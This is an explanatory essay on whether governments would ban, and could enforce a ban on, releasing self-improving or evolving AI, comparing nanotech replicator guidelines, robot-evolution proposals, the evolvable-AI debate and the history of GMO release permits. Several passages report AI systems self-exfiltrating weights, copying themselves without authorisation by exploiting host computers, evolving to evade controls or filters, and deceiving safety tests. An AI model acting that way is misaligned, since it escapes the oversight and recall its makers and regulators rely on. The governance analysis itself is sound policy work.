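# Banning the Release of Self-Improving or Evolving AI: Political Plausibility and Enforceability

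## The prediction, its terms and how to test it

A ban on releasing self-improving or evolving AI would make it illegal to let such a system act, and perhaps copy itself, where its makers cannot reliably recall it. The idea grew out of an older worry about machines that reproduce, which came with a prediction that governments would not tolerate such machines outside human control. It is uncertain whether governments would adopt such a ban and keep it, and also whether the ban would work, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

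An early and clear statement of the prediction comes from nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. Freitas (2003), in *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA*, a book on how the body would react to microscopic medical robots, wrote that "artificial replicators will almost certainly be very tightly regulated by governments everywhere". A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself. Freitas also thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, was unlikely ever to approve for general use a nonbiological device that could replicate, evolve or mutate inside the body. Freitas and Merkle (2004) repeated both claims almost word for word in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The danger they had in mind was "gray goo", tiny robots that feed on the natural environment and turn it into more robots.

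Freitas hedged both claims, and neither author wrote that governments would never allow such a machine. Writers who do say "always" are predicting that people will keep control of the machines. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined machines that multiply like living cells and expected their programs to stay "always under human control". Researchers who bred robots wrote in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) that their machines "will always be, within our expected boundaries and control". These forecasts about engineering don't settle what governments will allow, because a government could lose control of a machine it had banned or tolerate one that its makers controlled perfectly.

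The people who made this forecast also wanted regulation, so they are not the most neutral judges of whether it will come. Merkle had earlier written, in a book chapter on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that self-replicating systems "can and should be appropriately regulated". The 2004 book both predicts tight regulation and calls for a legal ban on unsafe replicators.

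The word "nonbiological" is important to the prediction. Freitas and Merkle point out that people already eat, sell and swallow replicators. Yeast makes beer, Eli Lilly began making human insulin with engineered bacteria in 1982, and pharmacies sold capsules that each contained billions of live bacteria. Regulators plainly don't object to replication itself, so the prediction can be right only if they object to something more specific.

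### Self-improvement, self-replication and evolution

Discussions of runaway AI tend to treat three processes as one. Each can happen without the others, so a law against one may not cover the rest.

*Self-improvement* means that a system improves its performance by changing its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), tools or instructions, or that it builds a better successor. One example is a laboratory's model that helps train the next model. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation, while humans will, at least at first, decide which systems get computing power. Self-improvement doesn't require a system to copy itself or build a successor. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe an AI agent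 (a system that carries out tasks by using tools) that refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

*Self-replication* means that a system makes a working copy of itself without a person carrying out the steps. A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, can make a million identical copies of itself. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, put most computer viruses in this class. Some viruses spread more than others, but mutation does not supply new variants. Robots can also self-replicate. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, describe robots from 2005, made of modules called Molecubes, that could build a replica of themselves. These robots had no genetic code and the replica was an exact copy, so there was no variation for selection to act on.

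*Evolution* is copying with inherited variation, where some variants leave more copies than others. Engineers have used it since the 1960s in genetic algorithms. In these, a program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. The program makes the copies, not the designs themselves.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) compares evolution with and without self-replication. In one version, small programs had to evolve the ability to copy themselves while they also evolved solutions to tasks. In a control version, the experimenters hard-wired reproduction into the system. Programs evolved in both versions, and their family trees had a similar overall structure. But where copying had to evolve, programs reached the same task from a wider range of ancestors, at every mutation rate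 tested. In that setting, at least, removing self-replication narrowed the routes evolution could take but did not stop it.

The step from plain copying to evolution can be short. The mathematician John von Neumann designed, on paper, a machine with one part that builds, one that copies the blueprint, one that coordinates the two, and a blueprint of the whole. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* considers adding a fourth part, with some extra function, to the machine and its blueprint. Random damage to the plans for the three core parts makes the offspring sterile, but offspring with a random change to the plans for the fourth part still reproduce and pass the change on. Some of those variants will then outbreed others.

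Freitas and Merkle wanted designers to prevent that step. They call a replicator "inherently safe" only if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and if it does not compete with living things for resources. Designers can make it depend on instructions broadcast from outside, or on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. For AI, the worry is that the step is still possible. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, cite AI systems that have copied themselves without an explicit prompt. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but warn that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

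### Who selects, and where

Biologists often state the conditions for natural selection in a form that Richard Lewontin published in 1970, and Boudry and Friederich quote it. There are three:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment.
3. Fitness is heritable: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

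Any population that meets all three of Lewontin's conditions will undergo selection, whatever it consists of. But the conditions don't specify where the variation comes from or who, if anyone, does the selecting. If kennel owners put down aggressive dogs and breed from gentle ones, gentleness spreads, and the dogs meet the conditions just as wolves do. Boudry and Friederich argue that these differences matter little for the theory but a great deal for predicting what the animals, or the AI systems, will be like.

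*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* makes the same separation in its model. Humans control the fitness function, which governs which lineages grow. The programs themselves determine the transition kernel, which gives the chances that a system of one kind designs a successor of another kind. Humans can therefore firmly control which lineages grow without having direct control over which successors the programs design.

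Müller and colleagues define *evolvable AI* as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract of their 2026 article, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two settings. In a *breeder scenario*, humans choose which variants get copied. In an *ecosystem scenario*, variants spread or die out in an open environment without human selection.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, applies this test to some existing systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and runs that version on sets of programming problems. People chose the problems, so they indirectly decide which agents have descendants. In Tierra, by contrast, small programs compete for memory and processor time with no goal set from outside, and parasites have evolved there. Selection in Tierra is blind,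 as in an ecosystem, but the programs run in a sandbox, a sealed space inside a computer. Because they aren't exposed to the outside world, a ban on release would not apply to Tierra.

An *open environment* is a separate idea. It means surroundings that no single operator controls, such as the internet, public roads or the countryside. Scientists have a reason to experiment in one. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) notes that sealed worlds such as Tierra typically produced a burst of novelty and then levelled off, and that some scholars think lasting novelty needs exchange with the outside. The paper's case study, Spore.fun, is a real-world experiment with evolving AI agents on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together.

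Rana and Singh turn this into a checklist of five questions for regulators. Can the system create new instances of itself? Do its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next? Does anything rewrite them? Does anything favour some versions over others, such as a benchmark, the market or success at evading controls? Can the system reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots? The first four follow Lewontin's list fairly closely. The fifth has no counterpart there, and a ban on release would mainly target it.

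*Release* means letting a system act, and possibly copy itself, where its makers cannot reliably recall it. A company can do this deliberately by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* also lists ways it can happen against the company's will, including theft, leaks and "self-exfiltration", in which a capable system sends its own weights and code to the outside world.

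### Three kinds of ban, two readings of the prediction

The word "ban" covers at least three different laws.

A ban on *building* forbids the system even in a sealed laboratory. Freitas and Merkle call for such a ban on replicators that are not inherently safe.

A ban on *releasing* these systems allows them in laboratories and factories but not in the open environment. The same paper describes how industry could operate under such a ban. Replicators would stay in a controlled plant and make simpler products that cannot replicate, such as a medical device that a doctor injects and later removes.

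A ban on *continuing to run* applies once the system exists and requires its operator to switch it off. It works only if the operator can do so. Eiben and colleagues propose that robots should reproduce only in a central facility with a "kill switch". Closing the facility would stop new robots from being made, but it would not recall those already outside.

The FDA forecast fits none of these exactly, because it combines a *permit regime*, in which release is illegal unless an authority approves the particular case, with a guess that the authority will say no. A permit regime amounts to a ban only while the authority refuses every application, however strict its rules are.

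The prediction can also be read in two ways. The political reading is that governments will forbid the release of such machines. The stronger reading is that the release will therefore not happen. Freitas and Merkle held the political reading without inferring the stronger one. Right after asking for national and international sanctions, they discuss "individual lawbreakers or rogue states" that might deploy unsafe replicators anyway, and they rely on technical defences against them. Boudry, writing about AI, thinks self-replicating agents in the wild should "likely be banned outright" but also finds it plausible that a release is "bound to happen", by accident or malice.

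The distinction between deliberate and accidental release is sound, because a law works through people's decisions to obey it, and nobody decides to have an accident. Suppose 1,000 groups could each release a self-improving or evolving AI, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. The probability that none does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and over five years it falls below 1%. One breach a year among a thousand groups would be a good record for most laws, but a single breach may be enough to defeat this ban because the system can copy itself.

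Evolution makes partial enforcement worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. It therefore demands that human control over AI reproduction be "absolute and complete", a standard few laws have met. A breach would not necessarily be catastrophic. Freitas and Merkle expected defences against rogue machines to be at least as good as those against germs, and Boudry expects a long arms race that neither side wins outright.

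The inference also fails in the other direction, because a technology may go unreleased for reasons unrelated to the law. Eiben and colleagues attribute the rarity of real-world robots that reproduce and evolve to technical limits, since in 2021 no 3D printer could make a complete robot with processor, battery, sensors and motors. We therefore can't infer from these robots' absence whether governments would tolerate them.

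### What would count as evidence

Governments have little experience with evolving AI, so much of the evidence has to come from related technologies: altered organisms, self-copying code, machines that learn, and autonomous weapons. These cases can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

| Question | Answers that favour the prediction | Answers that count against it |
|---|---|---|
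| What did governments forbid? | Release itself, in most countries, with the ban still in force years later | Only harmful uses, or a ban on release that gave way to routine permits |
| What made them forbid or permit it? | Concern about losing control of something that copies or changes itself | Profit, military advantage or public benefit outweighed that concern |
| Who broke the rule, and how did anyone find out? | Few people, whom inspectors caught early | Many people, or a few whom the authorities noticed too late |
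| Could anyone undo a release? | Yes, by recall, shutdown or eradication | No, the copies persisted |

What governments banned, and why, is evidence about the political reading of the prediction, while breaches and recalls are evidence about the stronger reading, that a ban works. A ban that governments adopt and defend for decades but fail to enforce would therefore confirm the political reading and refute the stronger one.

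The prediction that release will be banned "everywhere" is false if even one large country permits release. That country's permission may also make other countries' bans ineffective, if the AI can spread across borders on its own. A short list of known breaches is weak evidence of compliance, because it leaves out undiscovered breaches. It is stronger evidence where someone looked for breaches with a method that could have found them.

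## Proposals to forbid machines that reproduce in the open

Three groups of researchers have drafted rules against machines that reproduce outside human control: nanotechnologists in 2000, robot researchers in 2021, and two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher in 2026. None of these drafts is law, so we can't learn from them whether governments would keep such a ban. But the drafts specify what to forbid, and the researchers also explained how they expected the rules to fail.

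### Nanotechnology: the Foresight Guidelines

The nanotechnologists' rules began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, which the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation sponsored. The participants included Merkle and Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had warned of runaway replicators. According to Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), they were still debating whether their draft was ready for the public when *Wired* magazine printed a warning by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, in April 2000. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing paper summarises Joy's argument as a warning that converging technologies could produce intelligent, self-replicating, nanoscale robots with potentially destructive consequences. The Foresight Institute released the first public version of the rules that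 June, in the announcement *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

The Foresight Institute's 2000 text is much stricter about replication than about evolution. It forbids any artificial replicator that could copy itself in nature or anywhere else outside human control, but evolution in a factory whose machines copy themselves is only "discouraged", as is mutation outside a sealed laboratory. The replication rule also goes further than a ban on release, which would only require the owner to keep the machine contained. Under this rule, the machine must be unable to copy itself even if somebody let it out, so an accident would do little harm.

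The same text lists ways to build such a machine. As described earlier, it could need an artificial "vitamin" that it can't get outside the factory, or it could stop copying itself when it no longer receives broadcast instructions. It could also have a termination date, or its designers could route its control signals through the whole device, so that a broken-off part does nothing.

Another safeguard, meant to prevent evolution, is to encrypt the machine's blueprint so that any copying error randomises all of it. In living things, many copying errors change the offspring only slightly, and selection acts on those slight differences. An error in the encrypted blueprint would instead produce offspring that don't function, leaving selection no variation to act on.

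These measures all protect against accidents by a builder who wants to be safe, but someone who wants a machine to spread will leave them out. Partly for this reason, the drafters declined to endorse a treaty. They wrote that a perfectly effective ban on the technology could in theory avoid the danger, but a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. They preferred professional norms, insurance discounts for companies that complied and, eventually, inspections and penalties.

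Despite the 99.99% argument, an imperfect ban can still be worth having, because a few evaders are easier to watch and defend against than thousands of lawful users. The argument is decisive only if a single release is enough to cause the disaster, and the nanotechnologists generally thought that defences could cope. It is also an odd argument for a voluntary code, which is even easier to ignore than a treaty.

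Some of the same people did want a legal ban on the most dangerous machines. Freitas and Merkle quote Freitas's 2000 call for an immediate international moratorium on nonbiological "artificial life" hardware, or replicators that forage for themselves. The moratorium would have exempted software simulations as "essential preparatory work". One of the strictest proposals of the period would therefore have allowed self-copying programs, at least in simulation.

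Such a ban would have cost industry very little. Freitas and Merkle also quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, which judged that gray goo had "essentially no military and no commercial value". *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports a June 2004 paper in which Drexler conceded that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. Small tools fixed in place in a factory could do the job, and they would be inert if removed.

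The later drafts follow from that concession. In version 4 (2004), the Foresight Institute turned the rules into scorecards on which developers, companies and regulators rate compliance from 0 to 5. The guidelines called for manufacturing without self-replicating machines and for avoiding any other use of them "except in approved and controlled circumstances", which is the wording of a permit system. As before, any replicators that people built had to be unable to copy themselves in nature. They now also had to be "incapable of evolutionary change", whereas the 2000 text had only discouraged evolution.

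The position had softened slightly within six years. Version 6, which Jacobstein drafted in 2006, distinguishes autonomous replicators, which carry everything they need to copy themselves, from non-autonomous ones with many layers of control. Responsible organisations might use the controlled kind in medicine, environmental monitoring and security, and perhaps as an "immune system" against hostile replicators.

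Two critics thought the guidelines were wrong to emphasise self-replication. Lewis (2009) quotes Martine Rothblatt's complaint that the guidelines treat self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, yet devote nearly half their rules to it. Rothblatt proposed a treaty organisation with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicators, which would replace the prohibition with a monopoly. Lewis objected that self-replicating molecular machines were still decades away, so no research yet needed rules on how to stop them escaping.

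The drafters' chosen precedent also suggests that a ban might not last. They modelled their rules on the US National Institutes of Health guidelines for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different sources, which they admired because private laboratories voluntarily submitted their experiments for review. They also noted that the institutes had progressively relaxed the guidelines. Dyson, in a comment that Freitas and Merkle print, found the Foresight rules "a bit too cautious" and expected that they could be relaxed in the same way as experience accumulated.

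### What Congress did in 2003

In April 2003 the House Science Committee invited Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to testify, and an amendment to a nanotechnology bill then drew on the guidelines for its wording. The House passed the bill on 7 May. According to Freitas and Merkle, it called for a study of "safe nanotechnology" within six years. The study would assess the need for standards on several subjects, including self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release in natural environments, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

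The signed law called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", the process by which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures. In the text of the act that the National Academies reprint, a study on the "responsible development of nanotechnology" comes directly after it. Justia's copy of the US Code confirms that this second study covers both self-replicating machines and "the release of such machines in natural environments". Freitas and Merkle were therefore mistaken when they lamented that the law called only for the self-assembly study.

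The law gave both tasks to the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), has one chapter on responsible development and another on self-assembly, for which the committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005.

In these provisions, Congress asked about the release of replicators but did not forbid anything. This is weak evidence about whether governments would tolerate replicators. Legislators took the idea seriously enough to write it into law, but there was not yet a machine to ban or a company that wanted to sell one.

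### Robots: one place to be born

In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected that the first robots able to reproduce and evolve more or less by themselves would appear within a decade. Laboratories had already built robots from digital "genotypes", specifications that a computer can mutate or recombine. The researchers thought self-reproducing robots could be useful in mines, in nuclear power plants and on other planets, where they could adapt to their surroundings without waiting for an engineer.

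They describe three risks:

- *Multiplication*: the robots breed so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials, as a swarm of locusts strips a field.
- *Maladaptation*: selection for a task favours whatever gets the task done. Robots might take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber.
- *Domination*: the robots become better than people at thinking, physical work or staying calm, and end up arranging human life, perhaps kindly, as parents do for a child.

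Eiben and colleagues think that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm, because they have bodies and can cooperate in large numbers, as ants and wasps do.

Their main remedy would ban robots from reproducing in the open but still allow their release. Robots could work outside, but new ones would be made only in one or a few central facilities. Staff there could count the robots, cap the number built each day and test new ones before letting them out. They could also inspect each genotype before building the body and delete any that failed a safety test, leaving the off switch as a last resort.

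Eiben and colleagues then explain how evolution might get around these safeguards. They think it very unlikely that the robots would find another way to reproduce, which they call the "Jurassic Park scenario". To guard against it, designers could make the robots need an ingredient that people control, much like Foresight's vitamin. A more realistic danger is that robots stop sharing their operating data, so that nobody can monitor them. A compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box would partly solve that. Designers could also give robots a goal of not reproducing independently, but mutation can change goals too, so the facility would have to check every newborn's goals.

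People grow fond of machines, which could help evolving robots escape control. A keeper might give extra energy, or permission to breed, to robots with big eyes or lovely sounds, and those features would then spread. A keeper might also hesitate to use the off switch. Eiben and colleagues ask whether ending a population of evolving robots would be more like switching off a machine or killing a living being. They offer no experiment to support this concern, but it matters for whether a ban would last, because a government could keep the legal power to stop the robots but lose the public's consent to use it.

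The proposal depends on robots being hard to make. Someone who wants to breed them secretly needs printers, motors, batteries and an assembly line, all of which an inspector can find, but a program can reproduce without any of this equipment.

### Evolvable AI: the demand for complete control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, therefore have a harder problem. Their paper, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in April 2026, asks when AI becomes evolvable, how it would then behave and how people could govern it. Their chief recommendation is complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. The warning about imperfect control, mentioned earlier, rests on four steps:

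1. AI systems make copies of themselves, and the copies inherit small differences.
2. A control measure stops some of these variants more reliably than others.
3. The variants that it misses leave more copies.
4. The next generation therefore contains more variants that can evade the measure.

Unless control is perfect and no copies survive, it selects for copies that are better at escaping it. This argument assumes that the copies vary. Identical copies don't get better at hiding, however many an operator deletes, unless a person rewrites them.

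It is also too pessimistic. Boudry observes that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. That is a poor record, but the smallpox campaign succeeded even though vaccinators did not reach everybody. The virus died out before it evolved a way past the vaccine. The outcome depends on whether eradication is faster than adaptation.

Müller and colleagues think AI would adapt quickly because, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a system could pass on what it learned during its lifetime and improve its successors by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations. It would not have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but manipulates the behaviour of mammals. Müller and colleagues also argue that any efficient self-replicator will eventually divert resources that people need to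 survive, since AI and humans use some of the same ones.

### Are AI systems domesticated?

Boudry disputes how near this danger is. The disagreement began in 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems would undergo natural selection and so acquire the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources typical of evolved creatures. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's essay published in Quillette, describes his and Friederich's 2025 reply that selection by people who know what they want need not produce selfish creatures, even in a ruthless market.

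Boudry and Friederich distinguish domestication from its opposite, ferality, by who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* notes that house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them roam and choose their own mates. Boudry considers AI systems fully domesticated. Companies, customers and regulators all favour obedient and helpful systems, so selection works against selfishness. Boudry and Friederich do accept that superintelligent AIs "could pose a grave danger to human societies" if they went feral and reproduced without supervision.

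Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders changed fur colour and the taste of milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control a cow. AI developers select for intelligence, and humans can control animals because humans are more intelligent. Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

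Neither comparison is very good. A chess program can only choose chess moves, so its obedience is weak evidence about how a system that writes code and uses the internet would behave. Breeders also selected for tameness, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself states that millennia of breeding made domesticated species more controllable. The main uncertainty is whether selection for docility can keep up with selection for intelligence, which nobody in this exchange has measured.

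Boudry cites one relevant trend, the commentator Will Rinehart's finding that newer models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Müller and colleagues answer that evaluators of complex systems can only observe outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a test of 10,000 independent runs has only about a 1% chance of revealing a disastrous failure that occurs once in a million runs.

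Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* grants that this is probably true and "not without risk", but adds that dog breeders never understood genetics either. That is a fair description of breeding, but a breeder's mistake usually meant one bad litter. With a system that can copy itself, the rare failure might be that the system gets released.

### Many breeders, or none

Boudry seems to assume that someone controls the breeding. Müller and colleagues object that anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and easily copy and change them. Users, hobbyists and competitors choose which versions spread, and some select for virality, evasion of filters or offensive capability. Later users may undo a company's selection for docility.

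Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and the results varied because the breeders wanted different things. A criminal who develops an AI for attacks is doing the same with bad intentions, as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes to be addictive. In his view, the harm comes from human purposes and not from blind evolution.

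Boudry is right about the classification, but it matters less for a ban on release than he suggests, because a trait such as evading filters helps a system spread no matter who selected it or why. Each additional breeder is also another person who might release a system, by accident or on purpose.

The two sides agree on the facts about the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding system described earlier, but interpret them differently. Müller and colleagues describe it as "edging closer" to an ecosystem because its exploration is open-ended and its agents improve the coding skills with which the system modifies itself. Boudry replies that people still choose the tests that determine which agents have offspring, and that no agent reproduces in the wild.

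Boudry's argument about selection is the stronger one in this example, because humans set the goal and can stop the experiment. But humans don't write the variants, and a system that gets better at producing them would be more capable if humans lost control of it. A ban on self-improvement would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine as it stands, while a ban on release would cover it only if someone released it.

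The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that deception gives an AI agent leverage over people, which it could use to gain the ability to replicate with variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. A lineage of moths with false eyes on their wings survives by fooling birds, but whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies. He admits that the appearance "can be worrying enough". For an inspector, apparent deception may be just as bad as real deception, since a false answer in a safety test is misleading whether or not the system benefits from it.

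Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which models exploited weaknesses in host computers to copy themselves without authorisation as further evidence that time is short. Their original paper had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for an immensely long time, and that AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble.

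### Precaution and its price

The two sides apply different rules for acting under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues conclude that, because some experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

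Boudry objects that the principle covers the dangers of a new technology but not those of doing without it. He blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power would have avoided, and for tens of thousands of children stunted or blinded because governments blocked Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies vitamin A. During the pandemic, Denmark and many other European countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots.

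These cases count against the strong version of the principle more than against the Rio text, which calls for "cost-effective" measures and so requires someone to weigh costs against benefits. Müller and colleagues drop that condition when they plan only for the worst case, and such a rule could justify banning almost anything for which an expert can imagine a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a long-standing critic of the precautionary principle, accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for harms that are truly terrible and irreversible. Boudry also allows an exception, agreeing that even immense benefits would not be worth risking civilisation for.

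Despite his objections, Boudry, the most prominent critic in this exchange, joins the people he criticises in endorsing the proposal to "ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild". He argues that everyone knows what self-replicating machinery can do after a few million generations of competition. His position is consistent because the ban is narrow and would give up few of the benefits of AI, so his complaint about what precaution sacrifices hardly applies to it.

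Complete central control over reproduction would meet far more opposition than a narrow ban on releasing AI that copies itself. Taken literally, it would cover every open-weight model, since people copy and modify those without asking anyone. That would bring it into conflict with companies, researchers and hobbyists who have no wish to release anything that copies itself. The experts agree on the narrow ban, and only Müller and colleagues demand the broad one. If their argument about imperfect control is right, the narrow ban may not be enough.

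### Thresholds

Rana and Singh raise a practical objection to both. A regulator can't enforce the difference between a breeder scenario and an ecosystem scenario until someone works out how to measure it. They want developers to assess the whole agentic system, not just the model, for the five properties listed earlier, which range from making new instances of itself to reaching the outside world. Together, these assessments would show whether the system contains a working evolutionary loop.

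They would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of every prompt, memory state, tool library, model merge and deployment setting. Foresight's audit trails and the family trees that Eiben and colleagues want to log serve the same purpose. Release would then depend on explicit conditions:

- The system doesn't acquire cloud computing on its own.
- It doesn't deploy itself without supervision.
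- Every variant carries a digital signature, and someone can revoke it.
- The system runs in a sandbox.
- Independent logs record its high-risk uses of tools.
- It passes shutdown tests, set in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in circumstances unlike those of its training.

This is the most usable proposal, because an auditor could check most of its conditions. The five properties are vaguer, because Rana and Singh give no cut-off for any of them. An ordinary commercial assistant may have several already. Such an assistant keeps notes that later sessions read, it can rewrite those notes, customers favour the versions that work best, and it has a browser. A regulator would have to decide how much of each property is too much, and whether a system needs all five before the rules apply.

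The conditions also work best for systems that are still under control. If a system stays in a sandbox and its developer can revoke every variant, it has not really escaped. Revocation requires the computer running a variant to check the signature, and the computer's owner can turn that check off.

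## Genetically modified organisms: from a ban on release to permits

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, banned the scientists it supported from releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA. The ban held until 1981, when the NIH director approved the first exception. Farmers now plant genetically modified crops on about 200 million hectares. A bacterium with an altered gene still divides, mutates and competes with its neighbours, so this ban is a better test of the prediction than guidelines for machines that nobody had built.

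### Asilomar and the 1976 ban

Scientists in the field asked for the first restrictions. Soon after the earliest gene-splicing experiments in 1972, some worried that they might create something hazardous. As Lewis recounts, one fear was that genes from a cancer-causing virus would multiply inside bacteria living in the human gut. In 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments until the risks had been assessed.

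The meeting that followed took place on 24–27 February 1975, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants adopted the principles that scientists should plan containment as part of each experiment and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Lewis points out that the meeting's immediate effect was to end a pause in research, although Asilomar has a reputation as a pause itself. The meeting also helped to convince Congress that scientists could govern themselves.

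The NIH then wrote detailed rules. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of physical containment:

- *P1* was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- *P2* added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- *P3* also required air to flow into the laboratory, so that the whole room worked like a giant fume hood.
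- *P4* confined every experiment to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through gloves.

The rules also required biological containment, meaning the organism had to be poor at surviving outside the lab. Most experiments used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. For riskier work, scientists had to weaken it further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to send the NIH data on how well it survived. The artificial "vitamin" that nanotechnologists later proposed for their replicators would create the same kind of nutrient dependence.

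The NIH director announced the guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976 (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). They allowed most laboratory work under specified conditions but prohibited five kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release into the environment of any organism containing recombinant DNA. The NIH explained its concern in the environmental impact statement it published with the guidelines. If a dangerous organism found a niche and multiplied, ending the experiments "would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent" (quoted in the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*, 1985).

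This is the objection the prediction attributes to governments, and it led to a ban on release in the country where much of the research was happening. But the ban made researchers give up almost nothing. The director noted that deliberate release was not yet feasible and said the NIH could reconsider if that changed.

The NIH could also enforce the ban only on recipients of federal money, so it covered only part of the country's research. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and more than 100 witnesses testified, but Talbot notes that none of the bills reached the floor of either house. Private companies therefore remained free to ignore the rules, though the Congressional Research Service (1982) found that most complied anyway.

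Some towns went further than Congress. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the two riskiest classes of experiment at Harvard and MIT for six months while a citizens' board studied them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead, essentially under the NIH rules.

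### The ban becomes a waiver

The NIH kept the ban on release, but in December 1978 it let its director grant exceptions for experiments that presented "no significant risk to health or the environment". The same revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some altogether.

By then the NIH had decided that the original rules were too strict. A workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 had reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserted genes could not make it cause disease. This was a good reason to relax the laboratory rules, but it had little bearing on release, because K-12 survives badly outdoors and an organism meant for use in a field has to survive there.

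Commentators asked for definite standards on when the director could allow a release. He referred the matter to the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, but by 1985 there were still no standards. Meanwhile, he approved three releases. In August 1981 he allowed a Stanford scientist to plant modified corn, and in April 1983 he allowed a Cornell scientist to plant modified tomatoes and tobacco. Technical problems stopped both trials. The third approval, in June 1983, was for a bacterium.

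### Ice-minus in court

*Pseudomonas syringae* is a common bacterium that lives on plants and makes a protein around which ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California at Berkeley deleted the gene for that protein. They hoped that the altered bacterium, which became known as "ice-minus", would protect crops from frost by outcompeting the natural one.

In September 1982, the scientists asked to treat crops at six sites. The advisory committee voted seven to five in favour, with two abstentions, but the director postponed a decision. When the scientists asked again for a single site, the committee approved it 19 to 0.

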